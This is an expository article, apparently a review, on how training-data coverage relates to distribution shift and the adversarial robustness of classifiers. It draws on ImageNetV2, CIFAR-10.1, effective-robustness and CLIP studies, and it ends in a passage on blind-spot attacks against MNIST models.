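# Data coverage and the adversarial robustness of classifiers in deployment

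## Training data, coverage and adversaries

In machine learning, a classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label an email as "spam" or "legitimate", or a photograph as one of a thousand kinds of object. Developers collect labelled examples, and an algorithm adjusts the classifier's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the output matches most of the labels. Data coverage is the extent to which these examples resemble the inputs that the classifier later receives in use. Adversarial robustness is the classifier's ability to keep labelling correctly when somebody chooses or alters inputs to make it err. The two are related because an adversary can search for inputs unlike any of the examples, on which the classifier may do much worse than its published accuracy suggests.

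### One distribution for training and testing

The examples that the algorithm learns from form the training set. Developers hold back others as a test set and report accuracy, the share of test examples that the classifier labels correctly. A test set that many groups use to compare classifiers is a benchmark. The theory behind this practice treats every example as a random draw of an input $x$ and its label $y$ from a single source, the training distribution $P$. Training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss small,

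$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[L(\theta,x,y)],$$

where the loss $L$ is a number that grows as the output moves away from the right label. Since the test examples are independent draws from $P$ too, accuracy on them estimates accuracy on any further draws.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a good test result as a contract about aggregate performance on future data from $P$. Because the contract covers only average performance, a classifier can satisfy it and still fail badly on a rare kind of input. The contract also doesn't apply if the inputs in use come from somewhere other than $P$. The source of the inputs in use is the deployment distribution, $Q$, and any difference between $P$ and $Q$ is a distribution shift. Inputs from $P$ are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from a different source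 are out-of-distribution (OOD).

Spam filters face every common kind of shift. *"In vivo" spam filtering*, a paper that proposes the task as a challenge for data mining, lists difficulties including changes in the proportion of spam, changes in what counts as spam, and intelligent adversaries. Suppose a company trains a filter on last year's mail and runs it on this year's.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, changes, while the relationship between inputs and labels, $P(y\mid x)$, stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs and is then applied to cartoons. In email, the shift can come from spammers who disguise the content and layout of their messages, an example given in *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift* (2017). The disguised messages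 are still spam, but the filter has seen few like them. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016) adds that the shift can also come from changes in the products and scams that spam promotes.

Label shift, also called prior probability shift, is a change in how often each class occurs, $P(y)$, while the distribution of inputs within each class, $P(x\mid y)$, stays the same. If spam rises from 50% to 90% of all mail, a message whose wording is equally common in spam and legitimate mail goes from a 50% to a 90% chance of being spam. $P(y\mid x)$ therefore changes too, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains, and a filter tuned to the old proportions lets too much spam through.

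Concept shift changes what the label means. In another example from *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift*, users start to mark as spam a category of email that they used to accept. More data from before the change would, if anything, make this worse, because the filter was already trained on plenty of these messages with labels that are now wrong.

### What coverage measures

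To define coverage, fix a distance between inputs, and let $d_k(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to its $k$-th nearest training example. Coverage at radius $r$ is the probability that a deployment input has its $k$ nearest training examples within that radius:

$$C(r)=\Pr_{x\sim Q}\,[\,d_k(x)\le r\,].$$

An uncovered input is a valid input (for example, a real email rather than a string of random characters) that fails this condition. Whoever reports a coverage figure chooses the distance, $k$ and $r$, and readers can't interpret the figure without knowing all three.

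How close an input is to the training data depends heavily on how distance is measured. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that moving a picture sideways by one pixel makes almost no difference to a human viewer, but for most pictures it is a large change in any distance that compares pixel with pixel. Researchers therefore often measure distance between embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes to represent each input. Embeddings can also mislead, because two cases can have identical embeddings but different right answers, and then being close to a training example doesn't help. For example, a spam filter that only counts words can't distinguish two messages made of the same words in a different order. *AmbiModBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the effects of gene perturbations, pairs the distance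 from a test case to the training set with a measure of how much the right answer can vary between neighbours.

The direction in which distance is measured also matters. *Test-Time Coverage* (2026), which is about selecting training data for a known target, reports the average distance from each training point to the nearest test point. This is a reasonable measure of the training data's relevance. But a test input far from every training example never enters the average, so the average can be small even when part of the deployment distribution has no training data near it.

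When inputs fall into natural groups, coverage can be measured by counting the examples in each group instead of measuring distances. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (2018) defines a combination of attributes, such as an age band and a sex, as covered if at least $\tau$ records match it, where $\tau$ is a chosen threshold. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, weight the groups by how often they occur in deployment. Their blind-spot mass $B(\tau)$ is the total probability of all groups with fewer than $\tau$ training examples, so coverage is $1-B(\tau)$.

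Their experiments also show how much the answer depends on the grouping. They took 1,533 five-second recordings from motion sensors worn by two people and grouped them by activity, which gave 14 groups. Adding sensor tilt gave 44 groups, and adding movement intensity gave 78. Blind-spot mass rose as the same recordings were spread over more groups. With an even finer division, about 95% of the probability lay in groups with fewer than five examples. The figure was also about 95% for 275 hospital admissions grouped by diagnosis code, but that result was almost inevitable with so few records and so many possible codes.

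Coverage is easily confused with sample size, diversity, support and the absence of distribution shift. Adding a million copies of a newsletter already in the training set increases sample size but not coverage. Diversity describes how much the training examples differ from each other, regardless of $Q$. Mail in forty languages is diverse, but most of it is useless to an office that receives mail in one. The support of $P$ is the set of inputs that $P$ can produce. A message can lie within it and still be so rare that a finite sample contains nothing like it. Pal and colleagues stress this case because here $P$ and $Q$ are identical, so a test for distribution shift would correctly find none. The distribution can also shift without reducing coverage. If only the proportion of spam changes, every message may still resemble some training examples.

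### Threat models and adversarial training

Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example broadly, as an input that an attacker has designed to make the model err. Much of the literature uses the term more narrowly, for a small alteration to an input that the classifier had labelled correctly. A threat model states in advance what the adversary may change and what it knows. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the adversary knows everything about the system, from black-box attacks, in which it knows little or nothing and can at most submit inputs and observe the output. Grey-box attacks fall in between. Black-box adversaries are weaker, but their attacks can still succeed, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

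Write $S$ for the set of changes that the threat model allows. For images, a common choice permits any change that moves no pixel by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. Robust accuracy is then the share of test inputs that the classifier $f$ labels correctly under every allowed change:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)}\,[\,f(x+\delta)=y \ \text{ for every } \delta\in S\,].$$

Checking every $\delta$ is infeasible for most networks, so researchers run an attack, a search for some $\delta$ that causes an error, and count the inputs for which it finds none. A weak search misses errors, so the measured figure can overstate the classifier's robustness but not understate it. Such overestimates have been common, and Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that proved less robust under better attacks than their inventors had reported. The attack success rate instead measures the share of attacked inputs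 on which the attack causes an error. It depends on which inputs the adversary attacks, and some studies attack all of them while others attack only those that the classifier initially gets right.

The standard way to raise robust accuracy is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, formulate as a minimum over a maximum:

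$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the adversary's problem of finding the allowed change that increases the loss most. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent. Starting from a random point within the allowed set, the algorithm computes which direction to move each pixel to increase the loss, takes a small step that way, moves the result back into the set if it falls outside, and repeats. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered examples in place of the originals. If the loss at an input is small even for the worst $\delta$, no allowed change can fool the classifier there. NIST notes that this method usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs and adds computation, because an attack has to run throughout training.

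The average in this formula is still over $P$. Adversarial training therefore penalises errors only in a small neighbourhood around each input that resembles the training data.

### Two adversaries

How much that omission matters depends on the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues rank attackers by how freely they can choose the input. The most constrained attacker is given a random input and must change it so subtly that no human could tell. Others may change it however they like if the content survives, as when a pirate crops or re-films a boxing match to get it past a copyright detector. Freer attackers can build an input from scratch, but it must look unsuspicious or deliver a payload, such as an advertisement or working malware. A thief trying to get past the face recognition on a stolen phone has none of these constraints.

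A coarser division is enough for questions of coverage. Perturbing adversaries slightly alter a given input, while choosing adversaries pick any valid input that serves their purpose, however unusual. A spammer who needs to deliver one particular message is close to a perturbing adversary, but one content to deliver any advertisement is a choosing adversary. Robust accuracy, as normally computed, measures resistance to perturbing adversaries. It has little bearing on choosing adversaries, because they have no starting point to stay near and need only one kind of useful input on which the classifier fails.

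Academic work has concentrated on perturbation, but most real attackers focus on other methods. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a deployed system whose attackers would need altered inputs to be indistinguishable from the originals, and found no compelling example. Spammers, for instance, create images from scratch to get their text past filters. According to NIST, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020. The methods included masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people.

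Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) reviewed 77 papers on training data and robustness in *It Is All About Data* and reported that adversarial examples commonly occur where data are sparse. Sparse data may therefore help an adversary who perturbs inputs too, although the experiments in most of those papers used only images.

### A worked example

Take a filter for which 99% of traffic is covered, with an error rate of 1%, and the other 1% is uncovered, with an error rate of 40%. Pal and colleagues write overall accuracy as a weighted sum of accuracy on the covered and the uncovered parts, which here gives

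$$0.99\times 0.99 + 0.01\times 0.60 = 0.9861.$$

The filter would have an accuracy of 98.6% on a benchmark drawn from the same traffic, but this figure depends very little on how it handles uncovered messages. Accuracy would be 99.0% if it made no errors on them and 98.0% if it got them all wrong. A test set of 1,000 messages would contain about ten uncovered ones, and chance alone would move the measured accuracy by around 0.4 percentage points either way, as much as the uncovered errors lower it.

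If an adversary chooses to send only uncovered messages, each attempt succeeds 40% of the time. Assuming attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five gets through is $1-0.6^5$, or 92%. The chance would be about 7% for five messages drawn at random from ordinary traffic.

The 92% figure assumes that the attempts are independent, which may not be true. Suppose the uncovered part consists of two equally common kinds of message, one on which the filter errs 80% of the time and one on which it never errs. The average error rate is still 40%, but an adversary who picks one kind blindly and sends five variants of it succeeds only about half the time, because all five fail if the filter never errs on that kind. Gilmer and colleagues also observe that a social media site might ban an uploader at the first attempt, which brings the figure back to 40%. On the other hand, an adversary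 who learns from each rejection does better on the next try. Errors are also often repeatable, so a message that gets through once may get through every time after that.

### The argument in four premises

The example assumes, without showing, that the training data has gaps, that the classifier does badly in them, and that somebody exploits them. The full argument that high benchmark accuracy can coexist with easy attacks has four premises, and each could fail in a particular case.

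Gaps in training data are hard to avoid because features can combine in so many ways. Thirty yes-or-no features already allow more than a billion kinds of email. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, lists gaps as a limitation separate from the size of the training set, and gives the example of a collection of cat and dog pictures that lacks some breeds. Whether the gaps are wide enough to matter remains open. Most of those billion combinations may never occur, and many of the rest may differ from familiar emails in ways that don't affect the label.

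Training does not determine how the classifier behaves in the gaps in its data, and a small theorem in *AmbiModBench* shows why data alone cannot. Suppose the true answer changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, every training example has the answer zero, and a test case is at distance $\delta$ from the nearest one. The true answer there could be $+L\delta$ or $-L\delta$, and the data fit both equally well. Whatever a method predicts, its squared error is at least $L^2\delta^2$ in one of the two cases. This is a worst-case result for predicting a number. Real classifiers often extend sensibly beyond their data, so the practical question is how much the training procedure leaves to chance.

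D'Amour and colleagues measured this by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, that differed only in the random seed. On the test images of ImageNet, a large photograph benchmark, all of them scored close to 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of those images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings, the spread in accuracy was only about twice that on the ImageNet test images, but two networks chosen at random disagreed on 51% of the images, against 25% for ImageNet images of the same classes. The pixelated and ObjectNet images are only stand-ins for uncovered inputs, since the experiment didn't measure their distance from the training set. Still, the results show that networks trained identically except for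 the seed, with nearly identical test scores, can behave differently on other inputs. The study also counts against Valdenegro-Toro's stronger statement that failure is almost guaranteed outside the training set, because a larger network in it still labelled 52% of ObjectNet correctly.

A benchmark usually has the same gaps as the training data, because developers make the test set by setting aside a random part of one collection. The benchmark in the worked example did contain the uncovered 1%. If the collectors had never gathered such messages, the benchmark would have shown 99% and would not have revealed the problem. Accuracy has fallen even on new test sets that researchers built by carefully following the original procedures of two well-known image benchmarks. Stress tests and statistical estimates of coverage can expose some gaps, but ordinary held-out test sets are not designed to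 find them.

Adversaries can find gaps in coverage, and they seem to need little skill to do so. Gilmer and colleagues collected examples from Twitter of users fooling "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a picture contains a hot dog, with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in costume. The same paper describes an attack that draws a random straight line across a handwritten digit. Against a classifier with adversarial training, the attack needed a median of six queries to cause an error. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of the optimisation methods common in the academic literature. However, the uncertain pages went to human analysts, so they did not automatically get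 through.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, think that for most companies, no one will bother to look for inputs that fool their classifiers. Their simplest model assumes that all errors are equally harmful, every attack on an ordinary classifier succeeds, and a robust classifier errs no more often on attacks than on other inputs. If the ordinary classifier is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust one is better only if its accuracy stays above 94.05%. Adversarial training often lowers accuracy by more than this 0.95-point margin. The required accuracy is lower when a successful attack does far more damage than an ordinary mistake, as in their example of a fraudulent loan, where the money may already have left the country.

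## New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

To check whether a benchmark score carries over to new inputs from the same source, researchers need a second test set that nobody has used to build or choose classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made one each for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two heavily used image benchmarks. No adversary helped choose the images, so any drop in accuracy comes from ordinary differences between the original and new test sets.

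### Repeating the original procedures

CIFAR-10 consists of tiny colour pictures in ten classes. Its makers took them from a larger collection, Tiny Images, and paid students to label them. Recht and colleagues drew new pictures from Tiny Images, matching CIFAR-10's mix of search keywords within each class. Two graduate students among the authors then labelled them, following the same instructions as the original labellers. The new set, CIFAR-10.1, has 2,000 images.

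ImageNet's makers had collected candidate photographs from Flickr and other sites and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to pick out the images in a grid that showed a given class. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who pick it for its class, a rough measure of how easily people recognise it. Recht and colleagues gathered Flickr photographs from a similar period and showed each to at least ten workers. They also had workers judge some of the original test images, then sampled ten new images per class to match the selection frequencies of the originals. This gave the 10,000 images of ImageNetV2.

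Every classifier did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. (A first replication of CIFAR-10 alone, which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) reported in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, had found drops of 4 to 10 points.) A few of the models show the pattern:

| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop (points) | Rank, original → new |
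|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1 → 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 16 → 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 31 → 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 → 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 → 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 → 64 |

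To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the change in error into three parts. Let $S$ be the original test set, drawn from $P$, and $S'$ the new one, drawn from a slightly different source $P'$. Then

$$\mathrm{err}_S-\mathrm{err}_{S'}=(\mathrm{err}_S-\mathrm{err}_P)+(\mathrm{err}_P-\mathrm{err}_{P'})+(\mathrm{err}_{P'}-\mathrm{err}_{S'}).$$

The first term is the adaptivity gap. Researchers had tuned their models against the same test images for almost a decade, so the published scores might partly reflect the quirks of those images. The second term is the distribution gap, the effect of any systematic difference between the original and new test sets. The third is sampling error, which is rarely more than one percentage point with 10,000 images.

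If adaptation were the main cause, the newest models, which had benefited from the most tuning, should have lost the most. In fact they lost the least. On ImageNet, a straight line gives the new accuracy of a model quite precisely (both figures in percent):

$$\text{new}\approx 1.11\times\text{original}-20.2.$$

On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69, so a model that was one point better on the original test set was more than one point better on the new one. This doesn't completely rule out adaptation, because tuning might have inflated every model's score by a similar amount.

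The distribution gap remained the leading explanation, and another experiment showed how easily such a gap can arise. Recht and colleagues made two more versions of ImageNetV2 from the same pool of candidate images, changing only the selection rule. On the matched version, average accuracy had been 11.8 points lower than on the original test set. It was 3.2 points lower on a version using images that at least 70% of workers had picked, and 2.1 points higher on a version using the ten most often picked images in each class. All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs, yet the selection rule changed accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the difference between the worst and best convolutional networks published after AlexNet.

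### Why the ranking barely changed

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how a large drop can leave the ranking intact. Give every image a difficulty $\tau$ and every classifier a skill $s$, and suppose that the classifier labels the image correctly with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, accuracy on it is

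$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

A different test set has a different $\mu$ and $\sigma$, but these are the same for every classifier, so the more skilful classifier still has the higher accuracy. Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to both accuracies makes the relation between them exactly linear. The real ImageNet results also fit a line better on this scale than on the original accuracy scale.

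The model also explains why better classifiers lose less accuracy. Suppose the new images are hard enough to lower every score by 0.33 on the transformed scale. A classifier would then fall from 80% accuracy to about 70%, and another from 60% to about 47%. The first loses fewer points although both scores shift equally on the transformed scale, so a slope above one is weak evidence that better classifiers are also more robust.

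This whole analysis assumes that images have the same order of difficulty for all classifiers. That is plausible when two collections differ in how clearly the photographs show their subjects, but less so when classifiers rely on different cues and the shift removes only some of them.

### A bias in choosing the images

Matching the selection frequencies was meant to make the new ImageNet images as easy to recognise as the old. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argue that it didn't, because ten workers give only a noisy estimate of an image's true frequency. They compare the problem to matching fair coins with coins that always land heads, using ten flips of each. About one fair coin in a thousand will land heads all ten times and be wrongly matched with a coin that always does.

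The unfiltered Flickr pool contained many poor images. When one of them scored 75%, luck had probably helped, and its true frequency was likely to be lower. An original ImageNet image with the same score came from a collection that had already been through a filter, so its true frequency was likely to be higher. Pairing the two by score therefore filled ImageNetV2 with images that were slightly harder to recognise. In a simplified version of the process, with $n$ workers per image, the replication is a mixture in which a share

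$$\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}$$

has the selection frequencies of the unfiltered pool, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the pool's distribution. For $\alpha=\beta=2$, the share is 29% with ten workers and still 9% with forty.

Engstrom and colleagues then showed each image to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. Stricter screening of workers probably caused some of the overall rise, but it can't explain why the order reversed, since the workers didn't know which set an image came from. Reweighting ImageNetV2 by the new frequencies cut the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. Frequencies estimated from 40 workers are still noisy, and a statistical model that accounts for this noise reduced the drop to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. The slope of the line fell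 to 1.01 ± 0.09, which removes most of the evidence that each point gained on ImageNet brought more than a point on ImageNetV2.

The corrected figure depends on the form of that statistical model, and a different correction, the jackknife, left a drop of 4.6 points. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that even 3.6 points is too high, because their analysis ignores differences between workers, some of whom pick more images than others regardless of class. The bias itself is well supported, since it also appears in the original workers' data. Repeating the matching with five workers per image instead of ten widened the drop from 12 to 14 points.

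The correction doesn't raise any classifier's accuracy on ImageNetV2. It mostly changes the explanation for the drop in accuracy, replacing an unknown difference between the collections with a known one, that the new images are a little less typical of their classes. People seem to cope with this difference, as their accuracy is similar on both sets. The correction doesn't affect the drop on CIFAR-10.1, which didn't use selection frequencies.

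### Effective robustness

Because better classifiers score higher on both test sets, a higher score on the shifted one doesn't show that a classifier handles the shift any better. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate the two with a measure they call effective robustness. Let $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ be the accuracy of classifier $f$ on the standard test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy under the shift. Fit a curve $\beta$ that predicts the second from the first, using ordinary ImageNet models. Effective robustness is the amount by which a classifier beats the prediction:

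$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

NoisyStudent is an image network trained with 300 million extra images from JFT, a Google collection. The curve predicts a drop of 8.6 points on ImageNetV2 for a model with NoisyStudent's ImageNet accuracy. Its actual drop was 7.5 points, so $\rho=8.6-7.5=1.1$ points.

A classifier can have a high $\rho$ and still be inaccurate. One that guesses at random loses no accuracy under any shift, and mixing random guesses into a good classifier's output can raise $\rho$ while lowering accuracy on both the original and the shifted data. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in $\mathrm{acc}_2$ that a technique produces in a given model. A useful technique raises both $\rho$ and relative robustness.

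They tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions, ranging from blurred and attacked images to unaltered photographs from other collections. Of these models, 86 used some technique meant to increase robustness, such as adversarial training or special data augmentation. Many of the techniques worked on artificially altered images, but this rarely carried over to ImageNetV2. Across models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions, and of −0.05 with effective robustness to small adversarial changes. Recht and colleagues had seen a similar result on CIFAR-10.1, where an adversarially trained network fell almost exactly on the line for ordinary ones. (Later work looks for a similar line in robust accuracy, or uses such lines to estimate accuracy without labels.)

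Adversarial training improved effective robustness on some datasets. On one dataset of neighbouring video frames, which look almost alike to a person, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But their accuracy was on average 8.5 points lower than that of comparable ordinary networks, so a user would have been better off without the technique. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, one adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and also gained 5.7 points of accuracy.

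Only training on larger and more varied data helped across several natural shifts, and the gains on ImageNetV2 were small. They were 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000, and 1.5 for networks trained on a billion Instagram images. Size alone didn't guarantee a gain, since another network trained on JFT, with 300 times the usual amount of data, scored −0.23. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on random fractions of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second of the images per class. Accuracy fell, but the networks stayed on the same line.

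### Does coverage explain the benefit of more data?

A random fraction of ImageNet has the same sources and styles as the whole, while a web collection may contain sketches, odd angles and cluttered rooms that ImageNet lacks. Broader coverage could therefore explain why some large datasets help. The best evidence comes from CLIP, OpenAI's method for training a network to match images with their captions. The network can then classify a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog", without training on ImageNet's labels. OpenAI's CLIP models, trained on 400 million captioned images, lost about 6 points on ImageNetV2, half the usual drop.

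CLIP differs from ordinary classifiers in several ways. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested one by one whether these differences explain its robustness. To isolate the effect of language, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images. They then trained one network on the images with this text and another on the same images with class labels. Both followed the same line, far below OpenAI's models. Next they kept CLIP's kind of data but removed most of the language, training a network on 15 million Flickr images without captions and then attaching labels by searching the captions for class names. This network reached 35.7% on ImageNet, against 37.9% for a CLIP model trained on the full captions, and its effective robustness was similar. Changing the text prompts or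 the loss function also made little difference, which left the source of the images as the remaining explanation.

Fang and colleagues attribute the benefit to a more diverse training distribution, but their experiments compare whole collections and don't separate diversity from the collections' other properties, such as resemblance to the test images. ImageNet contains few sketches, so a test set of sketches is out-of-distribution for a network trained on it. CLIP was trained on a web collection that contains many sketches, so the same test set may hardly be a shift for it.

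In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, for the training image closest to each test image, using embeddings from a CLIP model. On ImageNet-Sketch, which contains black-and-white sketches of ImageNet classes, accuracy was 35% for sketches with no close counterpart in the training data and 69% for those with a near-copy. Coverage therefore predicts which images a classifier gets right, although sketches with close counterparts might also be easier for other reasons.

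To test whether CLIP's accuracy on sketches came from training images similar to the test set, they removed such images and retrained it. They started with 201 million images, including all of ImageNet's training set. For each test sketch, they deleted every image that was more similar to it than the most similar ImageNet training image was. Removing these 8.3 million images lowered accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same accuracy on the standard test set would be expected to score about 14%. The deleted images account for only about 5 of the 36 points by which CLIP had exceeded that prediction.

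With $k=1$ in the coverage formula, the reduced collection and ImageNet cover the sketches equally well at every radius, because each sketch is equally far from its nearest training image in both. Accuracy still differs by about 30 points, so coverage in this narrow sense can't be the main explanation. The experiment doesn't rule out coverage in a broader sense. Deleting the closest sketches of dogs leaves sketches of cats and photographs of dogs, and a network might combine the two. With a larger $k$, the reduced collection could have much better coverage than ImageNet, since it may contain many images at a moderate distance where ImageNet has one. The distances also come from a CLIP model, so they may miss similarities that affect a classifier's predictions.

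ImageNetV2 allows a cleaner comparison because its images are about as close to ImageNet as to LAION-400M. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M scored 62.9% on the ImageNet test set and 55.1% on ImageNetV2. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted predicts about 50% on ImageNetV2 for a model with that ImageNet accuracy, so the CLIP model scored 5 or 6 points higher than predicted, with no appreciable difference in nearest-neighbour distance.

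Adding more sources doesn't always help either. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite a finding by Nguyen and others that training on a mixture of two sources gives effective robustness between the levels each source gives alone. Their own figures fit this pattern. Adding ImageNet's training images to a LAION collection raised accuracy on both test sets, but lowered the advantage over the line on ImageNetV2 from roughly 5.4 points to 3.7. For a developer choosing data, the origin of new images seems to matter more than their number. Nobody has yet shown which property makes a source good.

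### Tests that may be too gentle

The straight line has led some people to the optimistic view that raising benchmark accuracy is enough to raise accuracy elsewhere. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, think the line often reflects a weakness in the tests. They are concerned with spurious correlations, patterns that help predict the label in the training data but fail elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives an example from a 2019 study of chest X-rays. Many images of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the classifier had learned to rely on the tube.

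Suppose one classifier uses only the lungs and is right 85% of the time in every hospital. Another also uses the tube, and scores 93% on the benchmark but 75% on untreated patients. The classifier with the higher ID accuracy then has the lower OOD accuracy. The difficulty model can't produce this reversal, because untreated patients are harder only for the second classifier.

Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions that a shift must meet before it can expose reliance on spurious features, and show that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading OOD datasets they examined still showed the line. On such datasets, a classifier that uses every pattern does well, because the shift never makes a useful pattern harmful. This would explain why ordinary training often matches or beats methods designed to ignore spurious features. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking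 for datasets in which an event, such as a pandemic, has changed the correlations.

The criticism has less force against ImageNetV2 as Recht and colleagues used it, because they were testing whether scores hold when the same procedure is carefully repeated, which requires the correlations to stay the same. But it does limit what their result can support. A stable ranking on ImageNetV2 is poor evidence of how classifiers will rank at a hospital with different equipment, and even weaker evidence of how they will rank against an adversary who can deliberately remove a cue. However, if researchers keep only the benchmarks on which the linear trend fails, they will overestimate how often it fails in practice.

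Even a dataset that shows the line overall may contain images on which it fails. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard OOD test sets for groups of images on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse. They found such groups in widely used benchmarks and report that some made up more than half of the test set. The groups were semantically coherent, so they are less likely to be chance results of a search designed to find reversals. An adversary who can choose the inputs could draw them all from such a group, and classifiers with higher benchmark scores would then be easier to fool.

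## Robust digit classifiers attacked on slightly dimmed images

ImageNetV2 and similar test sets measure the effect of input changes made without an adversary. For adversarial changes, theoretical work such as *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) had linked robustness to how densely the training data samples each class. In *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (2019), Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested this link directly on real images, asking whether an adversary's small changes do more damage on images that the training data represents poorly. They mainly studied a network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained on MNIST, a collection of small images of white handwritten digits on black.

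### Distance to the nearest training images

They measured how far a test image $x$ lies from the training set by

$$D(x)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\lVert h(x)-h(x_i)\rVert_2 .$$

Here $h(x)$ is the embedding of $x$ computed by an inner layer of a neural network, and $x_1,\dots,x_5$ are the five training images whose embeddings are nearest to $h(x)$. This is close to $d_k(x)$ in the definition of coverage, except that it averages the distances to five neighbours instead of taking the distance to the fifth. Results were similar for embeddings from ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and also for 10, 100 or 1,000 neighbours on CIFAR-10.

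Zhang and colleagues attacked only test images that the network had classified correctly. An attack succeeded if it changed the network's label while changing each pixel by less than $\varepsilon$. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing in MNIST's format), most successful attacks were on images with a large $D$, and the success rate tended to rise with $D$. German traffic signs showed the same trend.

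Distance therefore helps predict which images are vulnerable, but it may not cause the vulnerability. A 4 that looks a lot like a 9 may be far from its nearest neighbours, but it would be easy to attack no matter how many training images there were, because only a small change separates it from a 9. The study doesn't separate this effect from the effect of sparse data.

Zhang and colleagues also compared whole datasets. For each class, they projected the embeddings into a few dimensions, estimated the densities of the training and test images there, and computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two densities, which is zero when they are identical.

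| Dataset | Divergence, robust network's embeddings | Divergence, ordinary network's embeddings | Normalised distance | $\varepsilon$ (pixels from 0 to 1) | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.046 | 0.058 | 0.423 | 0.1 | 6.4% | 86.1% |
| MNIST | 0.119 | 0.095 | 0.399 | 0.3 | 9.7% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.571 | 0.143 | 0.672 | 8/255 (about 0.03) | 37.9% | 87.0% |

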